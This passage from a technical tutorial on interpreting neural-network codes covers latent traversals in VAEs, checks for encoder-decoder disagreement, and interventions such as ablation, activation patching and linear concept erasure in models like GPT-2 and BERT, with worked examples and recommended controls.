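
The posterior standard deviation measures the noise that the encoder adds for a single input, which can be much smaller than the unit's spread over the whole data set. Fifteen standard deviations is a distance of 1.5 for a unit with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 4.5 for a unit with a standard deviation of 0.3. Taking the range from the data is safer. For most of their models, Ross and colleagues used each unit's smallest and largest values on held-out inputs as the limits.

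The number of steps depends on whether a person or a computer will examine the results. Ross and colleagues showed people seven images per sweep from five random starting codes, with a button for more. Lang and colleagues had a computer measure the outputs, so they could use 1,000 steps for most data sets, starting from every training input or, for images, from 1,000 of them. A coarse sweep can miss a change. For example, if the decoder draws an ellipse only when the unit is between 0.4 and 0.6, seven evenly spaced steps from −2 to 2 will miss it, because they go straight from 0 to 0.67.

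### Turning the pictures into numbers

Lang and colleagues' method, FVH-LT (Feature Variance Heterogeneity via Latent Traversal), uses variances instead of a row of pictures. For each input and each unit, it sweeps the unit, decodes every step and computes the variance of each output (a pixel or a table column) over the sweep. Averaging these variances over the inputs gives a matrix with one entry per unit and output.

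These numbers have a simple approximate meaning. Suppose that moving unit k by a small amount δ changes output j by about gδ, so g is the slope of the decoder. Then

variance of output j ≈ g² × variance of the sweep.

For L evenly spaced values from −a to a around the starting value, the variance of the sweep is a²L(L + 1)/[3(L − 1)²].

Suppose a unit affects two outputs, with slopes of 3 and 0.5, and we sweep it through −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The variance of the sweep is (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4)/4 = 2.5. The first output takes the values −6, −3, 0, 3 and 6, with a variance of 9 × 2.5 = 22.5. The second has a variance of 0.25 × 2.5 = 0.625. The slopes differ by a factor of 6 and the variances by a factor of 36.

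With 1,000 steps over the same range, the variance of the sweep falls to 1.34, and the two results become 12.0 and 0.33. Variances from different sweeps are therefore comparable only after each is divided by the variance of its own sweep. This applies even within one model if the range depends on the posterior standard deviation, because the width of the sweep then differs between units.

The slope formula fails when an output does not change linearly with the unit. If an output equals the square of the unit, its slope at zero is 0, but over the same five steps it takes the values 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, with a variance of 3.5. FVH-LT detects this effect because it computes the variance from the decoded outputs. It doesn't detect direction, so an output that rises with the unit and one that falls equally fast get the same number.

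One of the tests used a simulated table with 24 columns and a VAE with ten units. Sweeping one unit gave variances of 15.0 to 15.9 in the first seven columns, 3.7 to 3.8 in the next six, and at most 0.6 in the rest. The second group's variances were about a quarter of the first group's, but distance scales with the square root of variance, so the unit moved those columns about half as far. Five of the ten units gave a variance of 0.0 in every column.

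Lang and colleagues average these matrices over several training runs, usually ten. Each run orders the units differently, so they first match units between runs by correlating their matrix rows. The average describes what the training method tends to produce, and any single model may differ from it.

For images, the pixel variances for each unit form a heat map that shows where the image changes but not how. Enlarging a heart and rotating it can change many of the same pixels along its outline, so someone still has to look at the decoded images.

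### Comparing sweeps with a regression on the same codes

Lang and colleagues also interpret the codes with a second method, which uses the encoder but not the decoder. They fit a sparse linear regression that predicts each unit's posterior mean from the input columns. The regression splits each coefficient into a part shared by several units and a part specific to one unit, and the specific parts form another matrix of units by columns.

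They compare the two methods using heat maps and a separation index, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when different units are linked to different columns. They conclude that the methods generally give consistent results, but the index only partly supports this. On a simulated table with 15 columns, their own VAE scored 0.89 with sweeps and 0.98 with the regression, but a β-VAE scored 0.37 and 0.91. On the wine data, one of the six models had the lowest score by sweeps (0.09) and the second highest by regression (0.72). Even equal scores would not show that both methods link the same columns to the same unit.

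Some disagreement between a sparse regression and a sweep is to be expected, even if the encoder and decoder match. The regression, like the lasso in DCI, can drop one of two nearly identical columns, whereas the sweep changes both. When only the sweep links a column to a unit, it is worth checking for a near-copy of that column before attributing the disagreement to the model.

### Swapping units between inputs and using a judge

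Moving one unit at a time can miss a factor that the decoder derives from several units together. Barami, Berman and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem in *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic*, which presents a benchmark for sequence models with six data sets of video, music and air-quality measurements. Their swap-based search encodes two sequences, exchanges a group of units between the codes and decodes the results. A classifier trained beforehand to recognise the factors then labels the outputs. If exchanging a group keeps changing hair colour, for example, the search assigns that group to hair colour. It penalises large groups, since exchanging the whole code would change every factor.

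A swap only inserts values that come from real inputs, so no unit leaves its normal range, but the encoder may never produce the resulting combination of old and new values.

The benchmark also has a faster method that assigns to each factor the units with the highest importance in a trained predictor, with importance measured much as in DCI. Barami and colleagues reported results only from this method. The method doesn't decode anything, so on its own it has the same limits as any other probe.

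However, the benchmark does test the assignments by decoding. In its multi-factor swap test, the units assigned to one factor keep their values while the rest of the code changes. The judge should then always recognise the kept factor and do no better than chance on the others. A poor result can come from the model or from a bad assignment. For one published model of animated characters, replacing the original assignment with the automatic one raised the score from 0.69 to 0.70 on the swap test, and from 0.67 to 0.71 on a similar test that draws new values instead of swapping them.

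Barami and colleagues acknowledge that their formula pushes scores upwards, so a score around 0.6 on this test may mean that the model has almost no control over individual factors. On a video version of dSprites, a plain VAE scored 0.60 even though its DCI modularity was 0.00. On the music data, four of the six models each scored 0.63.

The judge can also be wrong. For data without labels, Barami and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. On 100 samples from a set of videos of people talking, its labels matched human labels every time for sex, but only 72% of the time for lighting and 63% for shirt colour. Such errors could look like a change of shirt colour when the decoder had changed nothing, so the experimenter should also run the judge on pairs of unedited reconstructions.

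### Asking people to rebuild an image

Ross and colleagues tested whether people can understand what the units do. In their interactive reconstruction task, a participant sees two images decoded from two random codes and gets a slider for each unit. Moving a slider immediately changes the first image. The participant tries to make it match the second image, with at least 90% agreement for dSprites, and can give up after 30 seconds.

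The main experiment compared three models with five units each. One decoded the true factors, one was a plain autoencoder and one was a VAE. The data were dSprites and a set of curves, each the sum of a straight line and a sine wave. For each data set, 15 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk tried all three models. The table shows the share of puzzles they solved.

| Model | dSprites | Curves |
|---|---|---|
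| True factors | 75% | 83% |
| VAE | 51% | 63% |
| Plain autoencoder | 15% | 34% |

The models' MIG and DCI scores rank them in the same order. Participants who thought aloud gave similar reports. One named all five units of the true-factor model during the first dSprites puzzle but did not understand what the plain autoencoder's sliders were doing.

On MNIST, where the digit is the only known factor, 105 workers each tried one model. They solved 38% of the puzzles with a five-unit plain autoencoder, 40% with a VAE and 62% with a β-TCVAE, a VAE whose training penalizes dependence between units. They solved 73% with a β-TCVAE that was also trained on digit labels and had a separate control for choosing the digit. These figures probably overstate how well workers did with the harder models, because the analysis excluded anyone who solved no puzzles. It kept 88% of the participants who tried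 a ten-unit version of the model with labels, but only 42% of those who tried a ten-unit plain autoencoder.

Puzzles could also be easier with a model just because it can generate few different images, which leaves less to search through. Ross and colleagues found evidence against this as the main explanation. The MNIST model with labels reconstructed images more accurately than the ordinary β-TCVAE, so it could probably generate a wider range of images, yet people still solved more puzzles with it.

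In a comparison task, other participants saw only fixed pictures, either rows from traversals or groups of examples, and guessed whether a unit's value was low, medium or high. This task did not reliably distinguish the models. With groups of example curves, participants were right 81% of the time for the plain autoencoder and 65% for the true factors. Those who thought aloud said they had matched pictures without trying to understand the unit. The layout also affected accuracy. In rows of dSprites images, participants had trouble with horizontal position, where the shape moves along the row, but were almost always right about vertical position.

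Like the participants in the comparison task, readers who see a printed traversal in a paper may recognise a pattern in the row without being able to predict how changing the unit would alter another image.

### How a sweep misleads, and how to tell

A sweep can go beyond the values that real data take. If a unit's values follow the standard normal prior, about 95% of them lie between −2 and 2, so a sweep from −5 to 5 spends 60% of its length outside that interval. The decoder has had little training there, and distorted images at the ends of the row are poor evidence of how it treats real codes. A histogram of the unit's real values, drawn under the row of images, makes the problem visible. Each value may also be normal on its own but unusual in combination with the fixed units. To check for this, the experimenter can measure how far each edited code is from the nearest real code, and compare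 that with the usual distance between neighbouring real codes. (Edits inside other kinds of network carry the same risk.)

If all the images in a row look the same, the decoder ignores the unit over that range. Usually the unit has collapsed to the prior. In one of Lang and colleagues' face models, moving such a unit made no visible difference and its heat map was completely dark. A Kullback–Leibler divergence near zero between the unit's posterior and the prior confirms the collapse. In one MNIST model with 15 units, the divergence averaged about 8 for seven units and 0.003 for the other eight.

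If the row is flat but the divergence is large, the encoder puts information into the unit and the decoder doesn't use it, as with the spare copy of x described earlier. If changing a collapsed unit changes the image, that is a reason to check the range of the traversal. During training, the decoder receives random values from the prior for a collapsed unit, so it learns to ignore values between about −3 and 3, but training doesn't similarly teach it to ignore a value of 15.

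The effect of changing a unit can also depend on the starting point. In Ross and colleagues' curves, one factor sets the frequency of the sine wave and another sets its height. When the height is close to zero, the curve is nearly straight and changing the frequency has no visible effect. Someone who started from one of these curves would wrongly conclude that the decoder ignores frequency.

Averages can hide this dependence. If a unit has a slope of 2 at half of the starting points and 0 at the rest, the average squared slope is 2, the same as if the slope were about 1.41 everywhere. If the slope is 1 at half of the starting points and −1 at the others, the average squared slope is 1, the same as if the slope were 1 everywhere. Reporting the distribution of signed slopes over the starting points reveals both cases.

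Selected examples are another problem, and readers can't easily detect the selection. Barami and colleagues warn that pictures can mislead when a data set has many attributes or a model's output varies at random, and they recommend pictures only as a supplement to measurements. In one of their figures, a model called MGP-VAE turns a character's hair green when it should be purple, yet on that data set the same model had the second-best score of six in the multi-factor swap test, 0.86. Choosing the starting inputs at random before decoding anything, and reporting how many there were, guards against picking examples that make a model look better or worse than it is.

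Finally, a row of images can look smooth even when the code has a jump. In Ross and colleagues' true-factor model for dSprites, one unit represents rotation with values from 0 to 2π. Its lowest and highest values produce almost the same image, so the row shows one smooth full turn. But if an encoder assigned these values, the unit would jump from one end of its range to the other at a full turn, like the angle stored in degrees in the earlier example. The experimenter can find the jump by rotating the input in small steps and plotting the unit's value against the angle.

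### When the encoder and decoder disagree

The hidden jump is one example of a general limit of traversals. A traversal may use the encoder to find a starting code, but everything after that depends only on the decoder. If increasing a unit makes the decoded face smile, the encoder does not necessarily give smiling faces a higher value of that unit.

To check a traversal, the experimenter decodes each edited code, encodes the resulting image and compares the new code with the edited one. Over a sweep, the chosen unit's re-encoded value should rise steadily with the value written into it, and the other units should barely change. A collapsed unit returns the same value whatever was written. A rotated code can pass the test perfectly, so passing doesn't show that the unit corresponds to a single factor.

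The two values need not be equal. Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020), in *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder*, work out the case of a linear decoder. For one unit with value z, decoder weights w (one per output) and observation noise of variance v, the ideal encoder maps the noiseless output back to an average of

z × ‖w‖²/(‖w‖² + v),

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. If that sum is 4 and v is 1, a unit set to 2 comes back as 1.6. The encoder allows for noise in the image by moving its estimate towards the prior mean of zero. A constant shrinkage is therefore no cause for concern, but a change in other units or a sudden jump is. It helps to re-encode some unedited reconstructions first, to see how large the differences normally are.

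Cemgil and colleagues also showed that a normally trained VAE can fail this test. When they repeatedly encoded and decoded an image of a coloured digit, the image drifted away from the original. Training fits the encoder only to the training images. Even when training reaches the best possible value of the objective, nothing in the objective directly constrains the codes that the encoder gives to the decoder's own outputs.

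Their remedy feeds decoded images back into the encoder during training and rewards it for returning a code close to the one that produced them. They then trained a linear classifier to recognise digits from the codes and tried to fool it by changing input pixels by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy under this attack was 5.8% with the ordinary VAE and 88.1% with the new one. The new VAE's generated images were somewhat less realistic by a standard measure.

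Another version of the remedy freezes the decoder of an ordinary trained VAE and retrains only the encoder, using images that the decoder generates. This raised accuracy under attack from 5.8% to 72.8%. Because the decoder did not change, a traversal from any given starting code would produce identical images with both models, so it could not reveal how differently the two encoders behave.

Similar trouble can arise when people treat regions of the latent space as discrete codes, for example by clustering. *Lost and Found in Translation* (Hayashi, 2026) labels points in the space by two rules, one based on where the encoder places inputs and the other on which prototype the decoder's output most resembles. Codebook agreement is the probability that both rules give a random encoded point the same label. In a small model, agreement rose from 0.25 after 1,000 passes through the training data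 to 0.98 after 200,000. Agreement is also trivially perfect if both rules assign a single label to every point, so one has to report how many labels are in use.

Good training results don't guarantee that the encoder's and decoder's labels agree. *Perfect Reconstruction Cannot Show Whether Two Codebooks on a VAE's Latent Space Agree* (Hayashi, 2026) proves this by constructing two VAEs that reconstruct every input perfectly and have identical values for every item in a standard training report. Each model's latent space is a square divided into a grid, where the encoder's label is the row and the decoder's label is the column. In one model, every input lies in a cell whose row and column numbers match, so agreement is 1, while in the other no input does, so agreement is 0.

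Each decoder decodes its own encoder's codes without error, so the theorem concerns the labels attached to a code, not a loss of information. A table counting how often each row label occurs with each column label would show the mismatch, and renumbering the columns would fix it. Someone who names regions by decoding them, then uses those names to interpret the encoder's output without making such a table, could misinterpret that output.

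Hayashi also measured agreement in VAEs trained on MNIST. Over five random seeds, agreement averaged 0.77 for points encoded from real images and 0.53 for points drawn from the prior. If people name regions by decoding random draws from the prior, the names may therefore fit real inputs less well than they expect. An agreement figure measured on encoded images also doesn't apply to a traversal that starts from a point drawn from the prior.

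## Changing units inside a network and measuring its behaviour

In a language model, the layers above a code act as its decoder and produce a probability for every possible next word. An experimenter who changes a unit in the code has to look for a change in behaviour, such as a lower probability for the right word, because there is no picture to inspect.

### Ablating, shifting, patching and erasing

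Let z be the code for an input x, and zᵢ one of its units. Ablation replaces zᵢ with a value that carries no information about the input, either zero or the unit's mean over the data:

zᵢ ← 0 or zᵢ ← E[zᵢ].

Zero isn't always a neutral replacement value for a neuron. If the neuron's value lies between 4 and 6 for every real input, later layers have never received a 0 from it, but they have often received values near the mean of 5.

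A shift moves a code from one class towards another. If μ_A and μ_B are the average codes of classes A and B, then

z ← z + (μ_A − μ_B)

moves a code of class B towards class A. Adding such a vector while a model writes text is a form of steering.

Patching copies a value from a second input x′, so the unit only ever takes values that the network really computes:

zᵢ(x) ← zᵢ(x′).

A feature may lie along a direction, meaning a weighted combination of units, rather than in a single unit. For a direction given by a vector v of length 1, the patch is

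z ← z + (v·z′ − v·z)v,

where z′ is the code for x′. Everything at right angles to v stays the same.

Erasure removes whatever a linear probe could use to predict the feature. The simplest version removes the part of the code that lies along the probe's weight vector w:

z ← z − (w·z/‖w‖²)w.

Projecting out one probe's direction is usually not enough to remove a feature, because a new probe can often still predict it from what remains. *Null It Out* (2020) therefore introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a probe, projects out its direction and repeats both steps on the result until a new probe does no better than guessing.

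A small example shows how INLP can remove more of a code than necessary. Let a feature f be +1 or −1 with equal probability, let n be normally distributed noise with variance 1, and let the code have two units, u₁ = f + n and u₂ = n. A probe can recover f exactly as u₁ − u₂, so INLP removes that direction. Both units then equal f/2 + n, from which a new probe can still predict f with 69% accuracy. The second round removes that direction too, which leaves nothing of the code. Setting u₁ to zero would have been enough to remove f, since u₂ contains only noise.

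The method in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) makes that simpler edit by removing the direction that joins the two class means, which is u₁ in the example. In an experiment on removing gender from word vectors, this single projection blocked linear prediction about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed fewer of the other words' nearest neighbours.

*LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for an even smaller edit. In the notation of *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), with the code written as z, it is

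z ← z − Σ^½ P Σ^(+½) (z − μ),

where μ is the mean code and Σ the covariance matrix of the units. The factor Σ^(+½) rescales the code so that its directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. P then keeps only the direction in which the class means differ, and Σ^½ undoes the rescaling. In the example, LEACE subtracts f from u₁ and leaves the code (n, n). The average squared change is 1, compared with 2 for removing u₁ and 3 for INLP.

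After LEACE is applied, every unit has zero covariance with the feature, so no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess. A nonlinear probe might still predict the feature, for example if one class is more spread out than the other. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* adds that even a linear score can still have an AUROC above chance for the two classes.

### A patch on GPT-2

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, study how the language model GPT-2 Small continues sentences such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a book to". The right answer is Mary. A language model computes a score for each word, called a logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. The difference

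Δ = logit(Mary) − logit(John)

is the logarithm of the odds between the two names. It averages about 3.5 on this task, which makes the right name e^3.5 ≈ 33 times as likely as the wrong one.

Earlier work on the task had traced the main steps. In layers 7 and 8, a few attention heads (components that move information from one word's code to another's) record whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in later layers then use this record to copy the other name.

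To test whether the code at the last word contains the record, the experimenter runs the model on the same sentence with the names in the order "Mary and John", stores the code after layer 8, then runs the original sentence and overwrites its code with the stored one. Mary is the right answer to both sentences, so a patch that transferred only the answer would not change the model's answer. If the patch transfers the position of the repeated name, the later heads should copy the wrong name, John.

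Suppose a patch lowers Δ from 3.5 to 1.75. The fractional decrease is 1 − 1.75/3.5 = 50%. The odds in favour of Mary fall from 33:1 to about 6:1, but Mary is still the model's prediction. A decrease of more than 100% makes Δ negative, so John becomes more likely than Mary. Patching the whole code gave an average decrease of 124% and changed the prediction to the wrong name in 55% of cases.

Both sentences were intact here, but more often one run is "clean" and the other "corrupted", meaning the experimenter has altered the input so that the model no longer gives the original answer. The web note *Causal Interventions* points out that the direction of copying matters. Copying a clean value into the corrupted run tests whether it restores the behaviour, and copying a corrupted value into the clean run tests whether it breaks it. If two heads hold the same information, restoring either one may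 bring the answer back, while corrupting only one may do nothing.

Barez and colleagues give a common measure of restoration:

recovery = (patched − corrupted)/(clean − corrupted).

If Δ is 3.5 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 0.25 after the patch, recovery is 3.25/6.5 = 50%. The measure becomes unstable when Δ is similar in the clean and corrupted runs, because the denominator is close to zero.

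### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to test which grammatical features BERT uses to predict words. They erased one feature at a time from the last layer's codes, passed the edited codes to the part of BERT that predicts the word, and measured its accuracy. Accuracy was 94% before any edit, because in this experiment BERT's input included the word it was predicting.

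Removing directions can do damage whatever they encode, so Elazar and colleagues also removed an equal number of random directions.

| Feature | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Word accuracy, random directions removed | Word accuracy, feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 738 | 76% (11%) | 12% | 7% |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 90% (13%) | 56% | 12% |
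| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92% (32%) | 90% | 62% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 94% (86%) | 93% | 83% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85% (59%) | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83% (59%) | 94% | 94% |

A probe predicted phrase boundaries about 25 percentage points more accurately than always guessing the most common label, but erasing them did not reduce word accuracy at all. Erasing either kind of part-of-speech information, or named entities, reduced word accuracy much more than erasing random directions did.

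The result for dependencies is harder to interpret. BERT's code has 768 units, so removing 738 directions destroys almost all the information in it. Accuracy fell by 87 points when those directions were removed, but it fell by 82 points when random ones were removed instead. As a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the erased labels back to the model as extra inputs and retrained the final step. Accuracy returned to at least 92% for the other five features but only to 74% for dependencies, so erasing dependencies had removed more than that feature.

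They report that probe accuracy did not correlate with the damage. The rank correlation across the six features was less than 0.1 in absolute value (p = 0.87). This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because with six features a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The result also depends on using raw probe accuracy, which is high for named entities mainly because 86% of words have the same label. If we rank the features by how far the probe beats always guessing the most common label, the correlation with the damage is 0.77. Phrase boundaries are better evidence than this correlation that a decodable feature can be unused.

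### Measuring completeness and selectivity

As Harding warned, an edit can remove too little of a feature or damage other features. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, therefore test the edits themselves. They train validation probes on data not used to design the edits, and compare these probes' predictions before and after each edit.

The task was to choose the verb form in sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The targeted feature is the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", while the number of the noun just before the blank, "keys", should stay the same.

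Completeness measures how close the validation probe's prediction for the targeted feature comes to the goal of the edit. A counterfactual edit sets the feature to another value, so the goal is a probability of 1 for that value. Let d be half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Then

C = 1 − d(after, goal).

When the edit erases a feature with k possible values, the goal is equal probabilities for all of them, and d can be at most 1 − 1/k. The formula is rescaled to match:

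C = 1 − [k/(k − 1)] d(after, goal).

Selectivity measures how little the prediction for the other feature changes:

S = 1 − d(after, before)/m,

where m is the largest change possible from the starting probabilities. (This is a property of an edit and has nothing to do with the probe selectivity of control tasks.) Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, R = 2CS/(C + S), so an edit that does badly on either gets a low score.

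Suppose an edit is meant to change "boy" from singular to plural, and the validation probe then gives plural a probability of 0.9. Completeness is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Suppose the edit also lowers the probability that "keys" is plural from 0.9 to 0.63. This is a change of 0.27 out of a possible 0.9, so selectivity is 1 − 0.27/0.9 = 0.7. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, 2 × 0.9 × 0.7/1.6 = 0.79.

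Suppose an edit with the same side effect was meant to erase the subject's number, but the probe still gives singular a probability of 0.8 and plural 0.2. The distance from equal probabilities is 0.3, so completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4 and reliability is 0.51.

Canby and colleagues compared six methods on BERT. RLACE, like INLP, erases a linear subspace. AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP, but moves the code to the other side of their boundaries instead of projecting it onto them. The other three train a nonlinear probe and change every unit slightly so that the probe predicts the new value. The table gives the scores for the last layer, with each method at its most reliable strength.

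| Method | Kind of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Counterfactual, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Counterfactual, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Counterfactual, nonlinear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Counterfactual, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Erasure, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Erasure, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

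All four counterfactual methods were more reliable than the two erasing methods. Comparing AlterRep with INLP is the most informative, because they differ only in what they do with the same probes. AlterRep also had the largest effect on behaviour. BERT chose the right verb form 98.6% of the time before any edit and almost never after most AlterRep edits.

The three nonlinear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. The erasing methods came last in nearly every layer. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode grammatical number less linearly in its earlier layers. If so, an experimenter who used only linear edits could wrongly conclude that those layers don't use grammatical number.

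The low erasure scores may partly reflect how erasure was measured. The subject of an English sentence is always singular or plural, so the validation probes were never trained on a code that lacks grammatical number. When such a probe makes a confident prediction from an erased code, the code may still contain the information, or the probe may be responding unpredictably to an unfamiliar input. The study also covers only one model and one task, with two features of two values each.

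### Edits that produce unnatural codes

Later layers may also respond unpredictably to unfamiliar codes. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025) shows how easily patching produces an off-distribution code. Suppose the codes of a class fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Combining the first unit of the code (1, 0) with the second unit of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin, outside the disc.

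They also compared edited codes with natural ones in language models. Shifts between class means, reconstructions by a sparse autoencoder, and patches along trained directions all moved the codes away from their natural distribution.

Some of these departures are harmless. If the next layer begins by multiplying the code by a matrix W, and Wv = 0, then adding v to the code has no effect on anything that follows. In other cases an unnatural code produces the expected output by an unnatural route. Grant and colleagues construct a small network to show this. It has four units, and the real codes are

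- class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0)
- class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1).

One neuron in the next layer computes z₁ + z₂ − z₃ − z₄ and outputs zero if the result is negative. It outputs zero for all four real codes. The difference between the class means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B code gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which the neuron outputs 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. The network classifies the edited code as A, as the experimenter hoped, but only because the edit activates a neuron that is inactive for every real A code.

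Such an edit can have further effects that the experiment doesn't reveal. In an extended version of the network, the output also depends on a number supplied by the context. The output switches to a third class, C, when that number exceeds 0.75 for the edited code, but only when it exceeds 1.25 for real codes. An experimenter who tested only values below 0.75 would miss this difference.

Grant and colleagues reduce the problem by training the patching directions with a penalty that pulls each edited code towards the average of natural codes with the intended feature values. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based language model, a small penalty brought edited codes closer to natural ones without making the patches less successful. In artificial data, it also helped the directions work on classes left out of training. They acknowledge that smaller departures from natural codes make hidden pathways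 less likely but don't rule them out.

### The subspace illusion

Makelov and colleagues describe a related problem with patching along a direction. Their example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input x to its output:

h = (x, 0, x), y = 0·h₁ + 2h₂ + 1·h₃.

The first unit varies with the input but is not connected to the output. The second is connected to the output but is always zero, and the third produces the output.

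An input of 1 has the hidden code (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 has the code (5, 0, 5). Patching the first code from the second along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes it to (3, 2, 1). The output, which is twice the second unit plus the third, becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch works perfectly even though it leaves the third unit unchanged. It takes the difference between the inputs from the first unit and writes it into the second, which affects the output but never varies without a patch.

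They found the same pattern in GPT-2 on the task with John and Mary. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that trains a direction so that patching along it produces the intended output. They applied it to the MLP of layer 8, a block of 3,072 neurons that had seemed to play little part in the task, and to the residual stream after layer 8, the running total of 768 numbers to which every layer adds its output. The MLP's output has 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 of its 3,072 dimensions can't affect that output. The table shows how far each patch reduced Δ.

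| What the patch replaces | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole code | −8% | 124% |
| The trained direction | 47% | 141% |
| Only the part of the direction connected to later steps | 14% | 128% |
| Only the disconnected part | 0% | 14% |

In the residual stream, the trained direction works about as well without its disconnected part. In the MLP, most of the effect disappears without that part, and patching the whole MLP shifts the output slightly towards the right name. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the MLP direction is an illusion. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

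Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, reject this label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activity often varies in directions that later layers ignore, so a good direction may have a disconnected part. In the three-unit network, they apply the test to the third unit, which everyone agrees passes the input on to the output. Its connected part is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that vector moves the output only from 1 to 1.8, so the test would wrongly reject the third unit.

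That calculation uses the connected part at its reduced length. If we first rescale it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output becomes 5 and the third unit passes. The supposedly illusory direction also passes, because only one direction in this toy network affects the output and both have a part along it. So the test can't distinguish the two here, with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues note that calling one direction faithful and the other illusory is artificial in this network, since rotating the hidden units would swap their roles. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP with other components.

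Wu and colleagues also criticise the evidence from GPT-2. Patching along the MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. The fractional decrease can be 50% even when the model's probability for the right name falls only from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had defended this measure by arguing that several components usually share a signal, so a component that supplies half of the required change matters even if it can't change the prediction alone.

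In a further experiment, Makelov and colleagues changed which facts a larger GPT-2 recalled, so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, for example. They trained a separate direction for each pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may just force one answer, and that it needs testing on facts it wasn't trained on.

The two groups agree that the residual stream carries the position and that patching along the MLP direction affects the output. They disagree about whether that effect reveals anything about the MLP's normal role. Patching the whole MLP gives the strongest evidence on this question, because it transfers everything the MLP computed for the other sentence and still doesn't move the prediction towards the wrong name. This test is worth running whenever a direction inside a component seems to control a behaviour.

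### Redundant units and compensation

A network may compensate for an edit, as well as hold redundant copies of a feature. In the Hydra effect, ablating one component makes another contribute more. Suppose a head adds 2 to a logit difference of 3.5, and ablating it raises a second head's contribution by 1.5. The difference falls by only 0.5, to 3.0, so the first head seems to matter a quarter as much as it does.

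*Causal Interventions* treats the effect of a single ablation as a lower bound on a component's role, because other components may compensate for the one removed. This holds if compensation is the only distortion. But an ablation that creates an unnatural code can also cause damage unrelated to what the unit normally contributes.

To detect compensation, the experimenter can record what the other components contribute before and after the ablation, then ablate the original component together with any whose contribution increased. The contribution of a unit that only holds a copy of the feature won't increase, so it is also worth ablating pairs or groups of units that carry the same feature.

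Testing units one at a time can also fail because several units may share a role. When Wu and colleagues trained patches on individual attention heads in layer 8 of GPT-2, no single-head patch changed any predictions. Patching the two most important heads together changed fewer than 20% of predictions, while patching the combined output of all the heads changed about 48%. Someone who tested each head separately would have concluded that the layer's attention played no part.

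### Limits set by the inputs and the measure

The effect of erasing phrase boundaries from BERT's representations depends on the input. When the word to be predicted was visible, erasing them did not harm BERT's predictions. Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiment with that word hidden, as it is when BERT learns to predict words. Accuracy then fell from 57.7% to 56.9% without phrase starts and to 56.2% without phrase ends, compared with 57.5% and 57.3% after random removals. This small drop suggests that BERT makes some use of phrase boundaries when it has to infer a word from context.

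As with traversals, an average effect can hide differences between inputs, so Barez and colleagues recommend reporting coverage, the share of inputs on which the effect exceeds a threshold set in advance. They also recommend checking that paraphrasing the inputs does not change the effect.

An edit may also work for one feature and fail for a similar one in the same network. In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) studied a network with a 192-unit code that predicts the paths of two colliding objects. To change an object's velocity, they edited the code once, along only four directions, and let the network predict the next 12 steps by itself. The predictions followed the path for the new velocity and passed the planned controls, but edits to an object's position failed the controls for specificity.

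### Controls to run

The experimenter should compare the effect of changing the chosen units with the effects of changing many random sets of the same size from the same layer. The spread of the random results shows how large an effect can arise by chance.

A random control is better when each random edit is scaled until ‖z_edited − z‖ equals that of the real edit. Matching only the number of units or directions can leave the edits different in size. For example, if a code has a variance of 9 along the feature's direction and 1 along a random one, removing the first changes the code three times as much. The random control in amnesic probing matched only the number of directions, so some of the extra damage may come from size alone. Liu and Chen also used edits aimed at the wrong target, to test whether the output follows the requested change or merely reacts to a change of the same kind.

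**Unrelated features.** Validation probes can show whether the edit changed other features in the code, and other tasks can show whether it changed other behaviour. Barez and colleagues define specificity as the size of the effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of the effects on all the behaviours tested, including the target. If ablation lowers accuracy by 30 points on verb agreement and by 5 points on each of two unrelated tasks, specificity is 30/40 = 0.75. Effects of 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05 points give the same ratio, so studies need to report the effects as well as the specificity.

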